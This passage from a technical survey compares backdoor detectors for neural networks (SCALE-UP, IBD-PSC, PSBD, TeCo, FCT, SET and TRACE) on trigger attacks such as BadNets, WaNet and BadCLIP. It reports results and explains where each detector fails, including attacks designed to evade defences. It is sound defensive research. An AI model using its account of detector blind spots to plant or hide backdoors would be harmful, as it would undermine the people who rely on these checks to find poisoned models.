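Besides white-box access and some clean images, IBD-PSC needs extra computing power. Running five altered models takes about five times as much computation as ordinary prediction. The defender can load all five at once, which takes more memory, or run them one after another, which takes more time. Hou and colleagues report a negligible delay, but they measured it with the altered models already prepared and running in parallel on different machines. Disk space is less of a problem, because the defender can store only the original model and recreate the others by multiplying some of its parameters.

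The method also depends on batch normalisation. Hou and colleagues repeated some of their tests on PreActResNet-18 and MobileNet, where AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.989, but both are convolutional networks that use batch normalisation. Vision transformers mostly use layer normalisation instead. *IBNorm* (2025), a study of normalisation methods, reports that layer normalisation performs much better than batch normalisation in vision transformers, while the reverse holds in convolutional networks.

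Layer normalisation also has a learned scale and shift, which a defender could multiply by 1.5 in the same way. But it computes its mean and standard deviation from each input's own features, so it turns the features (1, 2, 3) and (1.5, 3, 4.5) into the same three numbers. *SLaNC* (2024) explains that the first step of layer normalisation resets the length of the feature vector to one, and that in a large transformer such layers typically come before and after each processing block. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves a related result for one transformer design, in which multiplying the weights inside a block does not change the block's sensitivity to its input.

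Amplification should therefore build up much less in a transformer. Some would remain, because transformers add each block's output to a running total that bypasses the block, and an amplified block would contribute more to that total. IBD-PSC appears not to have been tested under these conditions.

In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SCALE-UP on vision transformers under three attacks with optimised patch triggers. AUROC was 0.81 for BadViT, 0.74 for TrojViT and 0.66 for BadCLIP, which targets a model trained to match images with text. At a threshold that caught 92% of the triggered images in the BadCLIP test, SCALE-UP also flagged 65% of the clean ones. These scores are well below those on ResNet, but both the attacks and the networks differ, so the comparison does not show that the network design caused the drop.

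Huang and colleagues propose a detector that disturbs nothing. It compares the transformer's attention heads, parallel units that each weigh the image patches differently. A patch trigger makes nearly all of the heads focus on the same spot, and the detector looks for this unusual agreement. Against BadCLIP, it caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones.

### Switching off parts of the network

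Defenders can also use consistency under amplification to find poisoned images in a training set by training a model on the suspicious data and then scoring the training images. In a CIFAR-10 set with 5,000 BadNets images, Hou and colleagues caught every poisoned image and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the clean ones. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was 0.5%.

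*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor detector that does not rely on batch normalisation. It disturbs the model with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's features. Engineers normally use dropout during training to prevent overfitting, but PSBD trains the network without it and applies it only when making predictions.

The researchers first tried a standard measure of uncertainty. They ran each image through the model several times with dropout on and computed the standard deviation of the confidence in the top class. For BadNets, poisoned images had much lower uncertainty than clean ones. For WaNet, poisoned images were sometimes as uncertain as clean ones or more uncertain, so the measure did not separate the two.

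Li and colleagues then tested whether the predicted label changed when they switched dropout on. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions for clean images changed, while almost none did for poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the clean images that changed moved to the attacker's target label. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call neuron bias. In their account, training on the trigger leaves strong paths to the target label, and when dropout removes the details that identify a ship or a frog, the network's prediction follows those paths. They also compared the model's last features for an image with and without the trigger, which differed clearly in normal use but became almost identical under dropout. On Tiny ImageNet, however, clean images tended to move to some other class, so a pull towards the target label cannot fully explain the changes.

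Some clean images keep their label under dropout but lose a lot of confidence, so PSBD scores the loss of confidence. If $c$ is the label predicted without dropout, the score is

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x)=P_c(x;\theta)-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}P_c(x;p,\theta'_i)$$

where $P_c$ is the confidence in $c$, $p$ is the dropout rate, $\theta'_i$ stands for the network with a random set of features switched off, and $r$ is the number of runs. Suppose a model gives an image 0.98 for "airplane" without dropout, and 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 in three runs with it. The average with dropout is 0.96 and the score is 0.02. A low score is suspicious.

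The defender has to choose $p$ without knowing which images are poisoned. PSBD chooses it using a set of clean images that need no labels. The set is 5% of the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. PSBD looks for a value of $p$ at which predictions change for about 80% of the clean images and for as small a share as possible of the suspicious training set by comparison. Any poisoned images in the training set widen this gap, because their predictions don't change. PSBD then flags every training image that scores below the 25th percentile of the clean set.

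The table gives detection rates averaged over seven attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%, with SCALE-UP applied to the same training sets. Each cell lists the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Training set | PSBD | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 89.9% / 24.4% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% / 19.2% | 45.4% / 33.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 72.2% / 25.1% |

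PSBD finds more of the poisoned images and discards fewer clean ones. A false positive rate of 12% to 19% may be acceptable for someone cleaning a training set, who can still train a model on the remaining data, but it would be far too high for a service that has to answer every request. The design also assumes that the defender trains the model, so these results do not show that dropout would work for a buyer who receives a finished one.

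Li and colleagues tested whether amplifying pixels and disturbing the model together would make triggered images stand out more. They multiplied each image's pixels by three, then applied their first measure, the standard deviation under dropout. Uncertainty rose for clean images under most attacks, as they had hoped. But for WaNet the gap between clean and poisoned training images shrank, and for Label-Consistent and Adaptive-Blend, a version of Blend designed to evade defences, the model was only slightly less uncertain about poisoned images than about clean ones. They dropped the combination because of these results and because they saw no good way to choose the multiplier without knowing the attack. They did not report combining pixel scaling with their final score, which might behave differently. They left vision transformers to future work.

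### Scaling attention in image generators

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion don't predict a label, so a detector can't test whether the label survives a disturbance. They generate a picture from a user's prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in a series of steps. A backdoor makes a trigger in the prompt produce content that the attacker chose, and it may change only one object or the style of the picture. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) argues that detectors for classifiers transfer poorly to these models because those detectors assume that the trigger determines the whole output.

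Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, took the idea of amplification from SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC and applied it to cross-attention, the mechanism through which the prompt influences the picture. At each position in the picture, the model computes a score for every word or word fragment in the prompt. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the weights determine how much each word contributes. Their detector, SET, multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

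$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

where $S$ holds the scores, $V$ holds the content that each word contributes, and $R^{\lambda}$ is the result. With $\lambda=1$ the model works as usual. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1, which gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With $\lambda=7$ the first word takes nearly all the weight (0.999), and with $\lambda=0.2$ the weights are almost equal (0.55 and 0.45). Multiplying after the softmax would only make the result larger without changing the balance between words.

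SET uses five factors (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20) and the first five denoising steps. For each factor, step and selected layer, it computes the mean squared difference between the scaled and the normal result. It trains a small neural network to map these differences for 1,000 clean prompts into a compact region around a centre, then flags any prompt whose differences map too far from that centre.

SET differs from SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC because it does not assume that triggered inputs are the stable ones. In typical cases, scaling changed the attention results more for triggered prompts than for clean ones, the opposite of what happens to a classifier's label. But the direction depended on the attack, so SET looks for any unusual response. A theorem supports this approach for factors close to 1, where the average difference grows as $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$. If $\Gamma$ differs between clean and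 triggered prompts, the two can be told apart. However, the theorem assumes this difference and does not derive it from the backdoor, and SET's actual factors are far from 1, so the support for SET comes from its experiments.

The researchers tested SET on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against five attacks, using sets of 1,000 prompts, half of which carried a trigger. AUROC was above 0.99 for three attacks with comparatively conspicuous triggers. It was 0.929 for IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure, and 0.834 for EvilEdit, which alters the cross-attention parameters directly. SET averaged 0.951 across the five attacks, while the best of the six rival detectors averaged 0.860. One rival, UFID, alters the prompt and checks how consistent the generated pictures are. It scored 0.999 on one attack and 0.137 on IBA.

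SET's threshold is less convincing than its ranking. It classified only 65% of prompts correctly for both IBA and EvilEdit, when guessing would get 50%.

The detector is also very sensitive to its settings. The researchers changed one setting at a time, and every change lowered the average AUROC from 0.951 to between 0.143 and 0.776. Training on 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000 lowered it to 0.445, and training on 800 lowered it to 0.618. More clean data should not make a good detector worse than guessing. The suggested explanation, that extra prompts enlarge the region SET treats as normal, does not account for the recovery to 0.701 at 1,500 prompts. Someone defending a new model would have no triggered prompts to check whether the published settings still work.

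## The view that triggered images resist some corruptions and fail under others

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC each apply one kind of disturbance and vary its strength. TeCo, short for test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation, applies fifteen kinds and compares the results. Liu and colleagues took them from a standard set that researchers use to test how well classifiers cope with poor images. Each corruption comes in five severities, and they fall into four groups:

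- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital changes: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The defence in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) also transforms the image to disable the trigger. Liu and colleagues object that it relied on a single transformation and so did not use the differences between transformations.

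### What corruption does to clean and triggered images

Liu and colleagues tested models backdoored by five attacks, applying every corruption at every severity to the test images. They measured accuracy on the clean images and attack success rate on the triggered ones. This gave them fifteen curves for each kind of image, one per corruption, showing how performance changed with severity.

Most of the curves for clean images lay close together and fell as severity rose. The curves for triggered images were further apart, because the backdoor kept working under some corruptions even at high severity and failed at low severity under others.

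TeCo therefore flags an image when the severity at which it loses its label varies widely across corruptions. Liu and colleagues do not claim that triggered images are more stable or more fragile than clean ones overall. An image that loses its label at the mildest severity of every corruption shows no variation, so TeCo does not flag it. TeCo also does not flag an image that keeps its label every time, although SCALE-UP treats that kind of stability as a sign of a trigger.

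Like the curves for SCALE-UP, these are averages, so the curves for clean images can be closely packed even if each image's robustness varies widely across corruptions. Suppose half of the clean images fail under mild noise but survive blur, and the other half do the opposite. The noise and blur curves would then be identical, even though every image would be more robust to one corruption than to the other.

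### From fifteen severities to one score

TeCo needs only hard-label access. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Submit the image and note the label.
2. Apply the first corruption at severity 1, then 2, and so on, until the label changes. Record the severity at which it first changes, or 6 if it survives all five.
3. Do the same for the other fourteen corruptions.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the fifteen recorded numbers, and flag the image if it is above a threshold $\gamma$.

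If $L_k$ is the number recorded for corruption $k$ and $\bar L$ is the average of all fifteen, the score is

$$\mathrm{TeCo}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}(L_k-\bar L)^2}$$

The table gives invented records for two images, with the corruptions in the order listed above.

| Group | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 6, 1, 6, 6 |
| Weather | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
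| Digital | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6, 6, 1, 6 |
| Average | 2.47 | 4.33 |
| TeCo score | 0.50 | 2.36 |

Image A is fairly fragile, but about equally so under every corruption, so its score is low. Image B survives ten corruptions completely and fails immediately under the other five. With a threshold of 1, the defender would flag B and accept A. No score can be much higher than B's, since the largest possible spread of fifteen numbers between 1 and 6 is about 2.5.

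TeCo makes at most 75 queries beyond the first. It can stop testing a corruption as soon as the label changes, so image A takes 37 extra queries and image B takes 55. SCALE-UP always makes five. The corruptions also take time to compute, especially the blurs. Huang and colleagues measured between 1.8 and 4.3 seconds per image for TeCo on a modern graphics card, and less than 0.1 seconds for SCALE-UP.

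A defender can save queries by testing only the milder severities. Stopping at severity 1 takes only fifteen extra queries, and each recorded number is either 1 or 2. The score then depends only on how many corruptions change the label, and is highest when about half do. Liu and colleagues varied the maximum severity from 1 to 5 and found that TeCo still worked well at low settings, though it generally improved as the maximum increased. Averaged over the five settings, AUROC was between 0.868 and 0.975, depending on the dataset and the type of network.

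### Results on seven attacks

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on five image datasets with two convolutional networks, PreActResNet-18 and WideResNet-101, and two vision transformers, MobileViT and Swin. The seven attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, ISSBA, LIRA and a low-frequency attack. LIRA learns an invisible trigger for each image, and the low-frequency attack uses a trigger meant to leave no artefacts in the image's frequency spectrum. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training set.

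The researchers compared TeCo with STRIP and a frequency detector, which looks for such artefacts without using the classifier. Both comparison detectors need clean images, and the researchers trained the frequency detector on the entire clean training set. The table lists each detector's average AUROC over the attacks, then the attack on which TeCo performed worst.

| Images and network | TeCo | Frequency detector | STRIP | TeCo's weakest attack |
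|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet | 0.918 | 0.888 | 0.584 | ISSBA, 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileViT | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.554 | BadNets, 0.682 |
| GTSRB, PreActResNet | 0.940 | 0.784 | 0.690 | BadNets, 0.869 |
| GTSRB, MobileViT | 0.940 | 0.826 | 0.667 | Input-aware, 0.847 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet | 0.920 | 0.865 | 0.656 | Low-frequency, 0.834 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileViT | 0.944 | 0.873 | 0.702 | WaNet, 0.898 |
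| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.741 | WaNet, 0.888 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileViT | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.717 | LIRA, 0.938 |
| ImageNet subset, WideResNet | 0.966 | 0.830 | 0.724 | ISSBA, 0.922 |
| ImageNet subset, Swin | 0.985 | 0.825 | 0.885 | BadNets and Blend, 0.978 |

TeCo's overall average is 0.943. Its average F1 is 0.939, but this uses the best possible threshold for each case.

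TeCo's main strength is that there is no attack it consistently fails to detect. The frequency detector often scores higher, and gets close to 1 on the input-aware attack in almost every setting, but it is close to guessing on WaNet. TeCo's weakest attack varies between settings. Its lowest score by far is 0.682, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT. BadNets is the oldest and most conspicuous of the seven attacks, and the frequency detector scored 0.989 on it. Liu and colleagues do not explain TeCo's low score. The patch alone is unlikely to be the cause, because TeCo scored 0.911 on the same attack and images with PreActResNet.

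The choice of target label made little difference to detection. With ten randomly chosen target labels on GTSRB for each of Blend, ISSBA and WaNet, AUROC never fell below 0.874. Small patches were no harder to detect than larger ones. On the ImageNet subset with Swin, AUROC was 0.996 for a patch covering 0.1% of the image and 0.978 for one almost nine times as large.

Attacks with many targets were harder for TeCo and STRIP to detect. When the label of a triggered traffic sign depended on its original class, TeCo's average AUROC with PreActResNet fell from 0.940 to 0.775, and STRIP's fell to 0.393, which is worse than guessing. The frequency detector stayed at 0.791, as expected, because it examines only the image.

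TeCo did much worse in an outside test by Huang and colleagues, who ran it on vision transformers against the same three optimised-patch attacks they had used to test SCALE-UP.

| Attack | AUROC | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 0.63 | 78% | 62% |
| TrojViT | 0.51 | 55% | 52% |
| BadCLIP | 0.89 | 99% | 40% |

TeCo did no better than chance on TrojViT. It did better than SCALE-UP on BadCLIP and worse on the other two attacks. Its scores with Swin show that it can work on transformers, so the optimised triggers are the more likely reason for its weak results. Optimising a patch to capture the network's attention may make corruptions affect it more evenly, though Huang and colleagues did not report results for each corruption.

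TeCo relies on an implicit assumption about the trigger, because its score can single out a triggered image only if some of the fifteen corruptions break the trigger much sooner than others do. Liu and colleagues present TeCo as free of such assumptions, but Hou and colleagues correctly count it among the detectors that depend on them.

### Where to put the threshold

A defender with no clean images has to choose the threshold in advance. Liu and colleagues tried a threshold of 1 in all their settings, and TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly on average for both convolutional networks and transformers. Guessing would be right about half the time, since the test sets contained about as many triggered images as clean ones.

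Accuracy varied widely around the average. With PreActResNet, it was 92% on GTSRB but only 65% on Tiny ImageNet, even though TeCo's AUROC there was 0.969. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 79%, so many triggered images must have gone undetected at the higher threshold. The same change lowered accuracy on GTSRB to 78%, so no single threshold suits both datasets.

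Accuracy rises to about 90% if the defender sets the threshold to the average score of ten clean images. Liu and colleagues report almost the same accuracy with a single clean image, which is harder to believe. On Tiny ImageNet with PreActResNet, they give 96% for one, ten and fifty images. At that accuracy, no more than about 8% of clean images can score above the threshold. But if the threshold is the score of one randomly chosen clean image, nearly half of the others should on average score above it, unless many scores are tied. A different image might have given a much worse result.

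TeCo often raises false alarms, even with the best threshold for each attack. At those thresholds, it caught 97% of triggered images and flagged 12% of clean ones on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet.

False alarms become far more common if the model has no backdoor. When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored models to a clean traffic-sign classifier, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images. They suggest that a defender could test a model by submitting a batch of clean images and counting the alarms. A buyer who uses TeCo as a filter, however, could block more than half of the ordinary inputs to an honest supplier's model. The result also limits the original observation that clean images are evenly robust across corruptions. This appears to hold in backdoored models, but in a clean model the robustness of many clean images varies widely, so the evenness cannot be a property of the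 images alone.

### Which corruptions carry the signal

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with only some of the four groups of corruptions. The table gives AUROC averaged over all the attacks, image collections and networks.

| Corruptions used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.780 |
| Blur only | 0.661 |
| Weather only | 0.637 |
| Digital changes only | 0.536 |
| Noise and one other group | 0.900 to 0.907 |
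| Two groups without noise | 0.708 to 0.756 |
| Blur, weather and digital changes | 0.771 |
| All four groups | 0.945 |

The TeCo paper concludes that the variety of corruptions matters, and the low scores for single groups support this. But noise matters much more than the other groups. The twelve corruptions without noise do slightly worse than the three noise corruptions alone, whereas leaving out any other group has little effect (AUROC stays between 0.923 and 0.938). TeCo may largely be detecting a difference between how a trigger responds to noise and how it responds to other corruptions.

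The results for different measures of spread also suggest that a few exceptional corruptions often produce the signal. The standard deviation and the mean deviation score 0.944 and 0.945, and the range, which is the highest number minus the lowest, scores 0.912. The quartile deviation, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the numbers, scores only 0.708. If a trigger fails at once under the three kinds of noise and survives the other twelve corruptions, the standard deviation is 2, but the quartile deviation is 0 because three numbers out of fifteen are less than a quarter.

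Liu and colleagues attribute the uneven robustness to the two-part loss used to train a backdoored model. They also built attacks that penalise this unevenness during training. The penalty made TeCo less accurate, but it usually weakened the attack or the classifier as well.

### Sorting training data by sensitivity

TeCo detects a triggered image by its uneven response to different corruptions. *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) makes the simpler claim that poisoned images are more sensitive to transformations than clean ones. Its defender has a suspicious training set and wants a model without a backdoor. Because the defender can train a model on this data and inspect its internals, the method measures changes in the model's features and doesn't need the predicted label to change.

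The idea came from a map of those features. In a backdoored model, poisoned images of many different objects form one cluster because the trigger dominates the features. When Chen and colleagues rotated the images, the cluster broke up and each poisoned image moved close to the clean images of its original class, while clean images moved much less. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that a small shift can disable a patch trigger.

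The measure is called feature consistency towards transformations, or FCT. If $f$ is the part of the network that computes the features and $\tau$ is the transformation, it is the squared distance between the features before and after:

$$\Delta(x)=\lVert f(x)-f(\tau(x))\rVert_2^2$$

Despite the name, a high value means low consistency. Suppose the model has two features, and a poisoned picture of a frog has the values (8, 1) because of its trigger. Rotation disables the trigger, and the features become (2, 5), which is typical of frogs. The measure is $6^2+4^2=52$. For a clean picture of a frog whose features change from (2, 5) to (3, 5), the measure is 1.

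The defender trains a model on the suspicious data for a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor, and then ranks all the training images by this measure. Chen and colleagues transformed the images with a rotation and an affine transformation, which can include shifting, stretching and slanting. They treated the 20% of images with the lowest values as clean and the 5% with the highest as poisoned, and left the remaining 75% undecided. For CIFAR-10, the clean group has 10,000 images and the poisoned group has 2,500. They report that both groups were nearly 100% correct in most cases.

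These fixed shares suit the experiments, in which attackers poisoned 10% of the data. That is 5,000 images, and the top group holds only 2,500. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, at least 2,000 of the images in that group would be clean, however good the ranking was.

Chen and colleagues built two defences on the sorted data. The first trains a new model in two stages. The model learns features using labels from the clean group only, then learns to classify with a penalty that discourages it from giving the suspected images their labels. The second defence repairs a backdoored model by alternately making it unlearn the suspected images' labels and training it again on the clean group.

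The second defence worked better. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.4%. Training from scratch left a success rate of 1.2% and an accuracy of 91.7%. The repair also cut the success rate of a version of BadNets in which the target label depended on the original class, from 88% to 0.6%.

To test whether FCT was responsible for the results, the researchers replaced it with three other measures and kept the rest of the repair the same. With FCT, all four attacks had success rates below 0.5%. A measure based on the training loss worked well against three of the attacks, but Blend still succeeded 24.7% of the time. The other two measures mostly failed.

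In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested how well FCT ranks an entire training set. They used ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%, or 0.3% for Adaptive-Blend. The table gives AUROC, treating high FCT values as suspicious. Trojan uses a trigger derived from the parameters of a trained network, and DFST changes the style of the whole image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet subset |
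|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.905 |
| Blend | 0.956 | 0.686 | 0.454 |
| DFST | 0.886 | | |
| Trojan | 0.861 | | |
| TUAP | 0.692 | | |
| Label-Consistent | 0.542 | | |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.423 | | |
| WaNet | 0.412 | | |

The average on CIFAR-10 is 0.721. The measure works very well on a small corner patch, but with WaNet it tends to rank clean images as more sensitive than triggered ones. Chen and colleagues had left WaNet out because the attacker in WaNet controls the training, but Pal and colleagues planted it by poisoning only the data.

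The low score for Label-Consistent is harder to reconcile with the original results, in which the repair reduced that attack's success rate to zero. Part of the explanation may be that the two papers use the measure differently. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the repair needs only the top 5% and the bottom 20% to be right, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that FCT was designed for rough sorting. Another part may be that they trained without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that teach a model to tolerate small changes. Their transformations included rotations of up to 180 degrees, and a model trained without augmentation may react strongly to an upside-down ship even when the image has no trigger.

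## Whether triggered inputs are more stable or more fragile than clean ones

SCALE-UP flags an image if too many of its amplified copies keep the original label, while TeCo flags an image if its label survives some corruptions but not others. The two methods disagree when a triggered image keeps its label under every amplification and corruption. All five amplified copies then match the original, so the scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is 1, the highest possible value, and SCALE-UP flags the image. TeCo records a 6 for every corruption, meaning the label never changed, so the standard deviation is 0, the lowest possible value, and TeCo passes the image as clean.

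The table applies both rules to four invented images, with a threshold of 0.5 for SCALE-UP and 1 for TeCo.

| Image | SPC value | TeCo score | SCALE-UP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its label under everything | 1 | 0 | flags | passes |
| B loses it only under mild noise | 1 | 2 | flags | flags |
| C loses it at once under everything | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
| D keeps it only under noise | 0 | 2 | passes | flags |

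Image B shows that an image can be both unusually stable under amplification and unevenly robust across corruptions, so the two observations are compatible. The detectors give conflicting results only on images like A and D.

Later papers sometimes overlook the difference between SCALE-UP and TeCo. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both as relying on triggered images being more robust than clean ones. That description fits SCALE-UP, but TeCo would miss a trigger that was robust to every type of corruption.

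### Which breaks first, the object or the trigger

Both views can be right, depending on whether a disturbance destroys the object or the trigger first. A clean image keeps its label as long as the model can recognise the object, while a triggered image keeps the target label as long as the model can recognise the trigger. Triggered images therefore look more stable than clean ones when the disturbance ruins the object first. They look more fragile when it ruins the trigger first, and the model then usually goes back to predicting the true class.

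Let $o_k$ be the severity at which disturbance $k$ ruins the object, and $t_k$ the severity at which it ruins the trigger. SCALE-UP then needs only

$$t_{\text{amplification}} > o_{\text{amplification}}$$

while TeCo needs the fifteen values of $t_k$ to be more spread out than the fifteen values of $o_k$. Neither condition implies the other.

The best evidence for this account comes from an appendix to *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. The researchers planted three backdoors in ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and altered the test images in several ways. The "faint patch" in the table is a 3-by-3 square at 20% opacity. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

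| Change to the image | BadNets patch | Faint patch | Label-Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% / 100% | 93.1% / 100% | 93.1% / 98.7% |
| Noise, standard deviation 20 of 255 | 36.4% / 100% | 46.0% / 99.5% | 44.6% / 99.6% |
| Brightness changed by up to 40% | 93.4% / 100% | 92.4% / 98.4% | 91.9% / 92.6% |
| Flip | 93.6% / 0.8% | 92.8% / 0.8% | 92.3% / 98.8% |

The BadNets patch is far more robust than the object under noise but far more fragile under a flip. The Label-Consistent trigger survives the flip because it is symmetrical. Stability therefore depends on both the trigger and the disturbance. Mild brightness changes do little harm to either the object or the trigger, so they would be useless for detection.

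### Three triggers under three disturbances

The account is useful only if it predicts results that researchers did not use to build it. The table lists its predictions for a bright patch, a faint picture blended into the whole image, and a slight warp.

| Trigger | Amplification | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright patch | Object fails first: confirmed | Object fails first: confirmed | Trigger fails first if the patch has fine detail: inference |
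| Faint blended picture | Depends on how dark the image is: inference | No clear prediction, and sources disagree | Fine patterns fail first, coarse ones last longer: inference with some support |
| Slight warp | Both fail at about the same point: contradicted | Trigger fails first: not confirmed | Both fail at about the same point: inference |

A bright patch is easy to detect by amplification, which leaves the patch's brightest and darkest pixels almost unchanged while washing out the rest of the image. SCALE-UP scored 0.971 on BadNets. Blur should disrupt a patch more, because it mixes the few trigger pixels with their neighbours. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), which describes a backdoor that survives when a customer adapts a pre-trained model, offers indirect support. Its attack success rate fell faster than clean accuracy as blur increased. But the success rate fell below 20% only when clean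 accuracy was pushed below 65%, and the attack used a specially optimised trigger.

Amplifying an image can strengthen a blended trigger in dark areas and erase it in light ones. Pal and colleagues built their blended trigger as 80% image and 20% pattern. If the pattern alternates between black (0) and white (1), the blended pixels on a dark area with a value of 0.05 are 0.04 and 0.24, and multiplying by 3 widens the difference from 0.2 to 0.6. On a light area with a value of 0.6, the blended pixels are 0.48 and 0.68. Multiplying by 3 pushes both to the maximum of 1, so the pattern disappears.

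Sources disagree about how well blended triggers resist small changes. According to *NCCR* (2025), a study of robustness measures, BadNets images are much more robust than clean ones, but triggers blended in at a low weight are often fragile. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which presents a way to train clean models on poisoned data, reports that most triggered images were robust to adversarial perturbations under both BadNets and Blend. The two papers may have used different blending strengths and perturbations. The faint patch that survived noise well does not resolve the disagreement, because it covers nine pixels and a blended trigger covers the whole image.

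Blur should weaken fine patterns more than coarse ones. *Checkerboard* (2026) tests this with a trigger that alternates from pixel to pixel. On CIFAR-10, weak blur left the attack success rate at 96%, while stronger blur cut it to nearly zero. The blur averaged over only 3-by-3 pixels, which probably left most objects recognisable, so in this case the trigger seems to have failed before the objects became unrecognisable. Making the pattern coarser restored much of its effect. A blended cartoon with large shapes should therefore withstand blur better than blended random noise.

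A warp is the hardest trigger for this account to explain because it adds no pixels of its own and shows up only in the object's displaced edges. If amplification washes out those edges, it should destroy the warp along with the object, but SCALE-UP still scored 0.918 on the warping attack WaNet.

A warped image may keep the target label under amplification for at least two reasons. The model may need fewer surviving edges to detect the warp than to identify the object. Or amplification may destroy the warp too, and the model may assign the target label to any image it can no longer recognize. The object-or-trigger account leaves out this second possibility, in which the label depends on neither. *PSBD* reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where clean images drifted to the attacker's label when dropout switched off part of the network.

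### Replacing amplification with noise

As a control, Guo and colleagues kept SCALE-UP's scoring rule but added random noise of increasing strength instead of multiplying the pixel values. If triggered images were stable in general, the noise version should have worked about as well as the original. The table gives AUROC for the versions that need no clean images.

| Attack | Amplification, CIFAR-10 | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Noise, Tiny ImageNet |
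|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.899 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.947 | 0.816 | 0.711 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.632 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.497 | 0.531 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.421 | 0.467 |

For the two visible patches at the top, noise works about as well as amplification, and on PhysicalBA it does slightly better on CIFAR-10. For WaNet and ISSBA, noise does no better than guessing. General stability cannot explain this pattern, because some triggered images withstand amplification but not noise. Guo and colleagues suggest that the features of invisible, full-image triggers are less robust, but they offer no theory of why these triggers survive amplification.

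WaNet's AUROC of 0.497 means that clean and triggered images lost their labels about equally often. ISSBA's 0.421 indicates that its triggered images were slightly more fragile than clean ones. These scores do not show that noise reliably destroys the trigger first. If it did, clean images would keep their labels longer than triggered ones and AUROC would be close to 0.

The clean images may have been unusually fragile too. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work in which dense attacks such as WaNet and ISSBA made CIFAR-10 models sensitive to noisy inputs, and they adjusted the training of some of their models to counter this. Fragile clean images would help SCALE-UP under amplification, because they would widen the gap in stability between triggered and clean images that the detector relies on. Under noise, the trigger may be just as fragile, which would close the gap.

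The control also helps explain why TeCo depends heavily on its three noise corruptions. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.915 for WaNet and 0.868 for ISSBA on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet. These triggers probably fail under noise and survive some of the other corruptions, like the trigger in image B. BadNets may instead produce a high TeCo score by surviving noise and failing under corruptions that blur or move the patch. This is an inference, since TeCo's score does not record which corruptions changed the label.

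A trigger that survived nearly all fifteen corruptions would be hard for TeCo to detect. That could explain TeCo's score of only 0.682 on BadNets with MobileViT, but confirming it would require checking the severities recorded for those images.

### Detectors that look for both signs

Zhang and colleagues combine two opposite signs of a trigger in one detector, TRACE, for models that locate and label several objects in a picture. These models rely partly on context, so they recognise a car on a road more easily than a car in the sky. TRACE blends different backgrounds faintly into the image and measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies. If a trigger makes the model detect a non-existent person, the model's confidence in that person should stay steady on any background. In one example with 50 backgrounds, the variance for the trigger was only 0.008.

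The second test adds small foreground patches to the image. Zhang and colleagues introduced it for triggers that make an object vanish, because a missing object has no confidence score to measure. Triggered images gave less consistent results than clean ones in this test, so TRACE treats high stability in the first test and low stability in the second as evidence of a trigger.

*STEP* applies a similar idea to speech. Its detector needs only hard-label access and disturbs each recording in two ways:

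- Semantic-breaking disturbances damage what the model is supposed to recognise. STEP mixes the recording with a random clean one, using three mixing ratios and five random recordings for each. It notes the share of mixtures at each ratio that change the label. A trigger that outlasts the speech should give an unusually low share.
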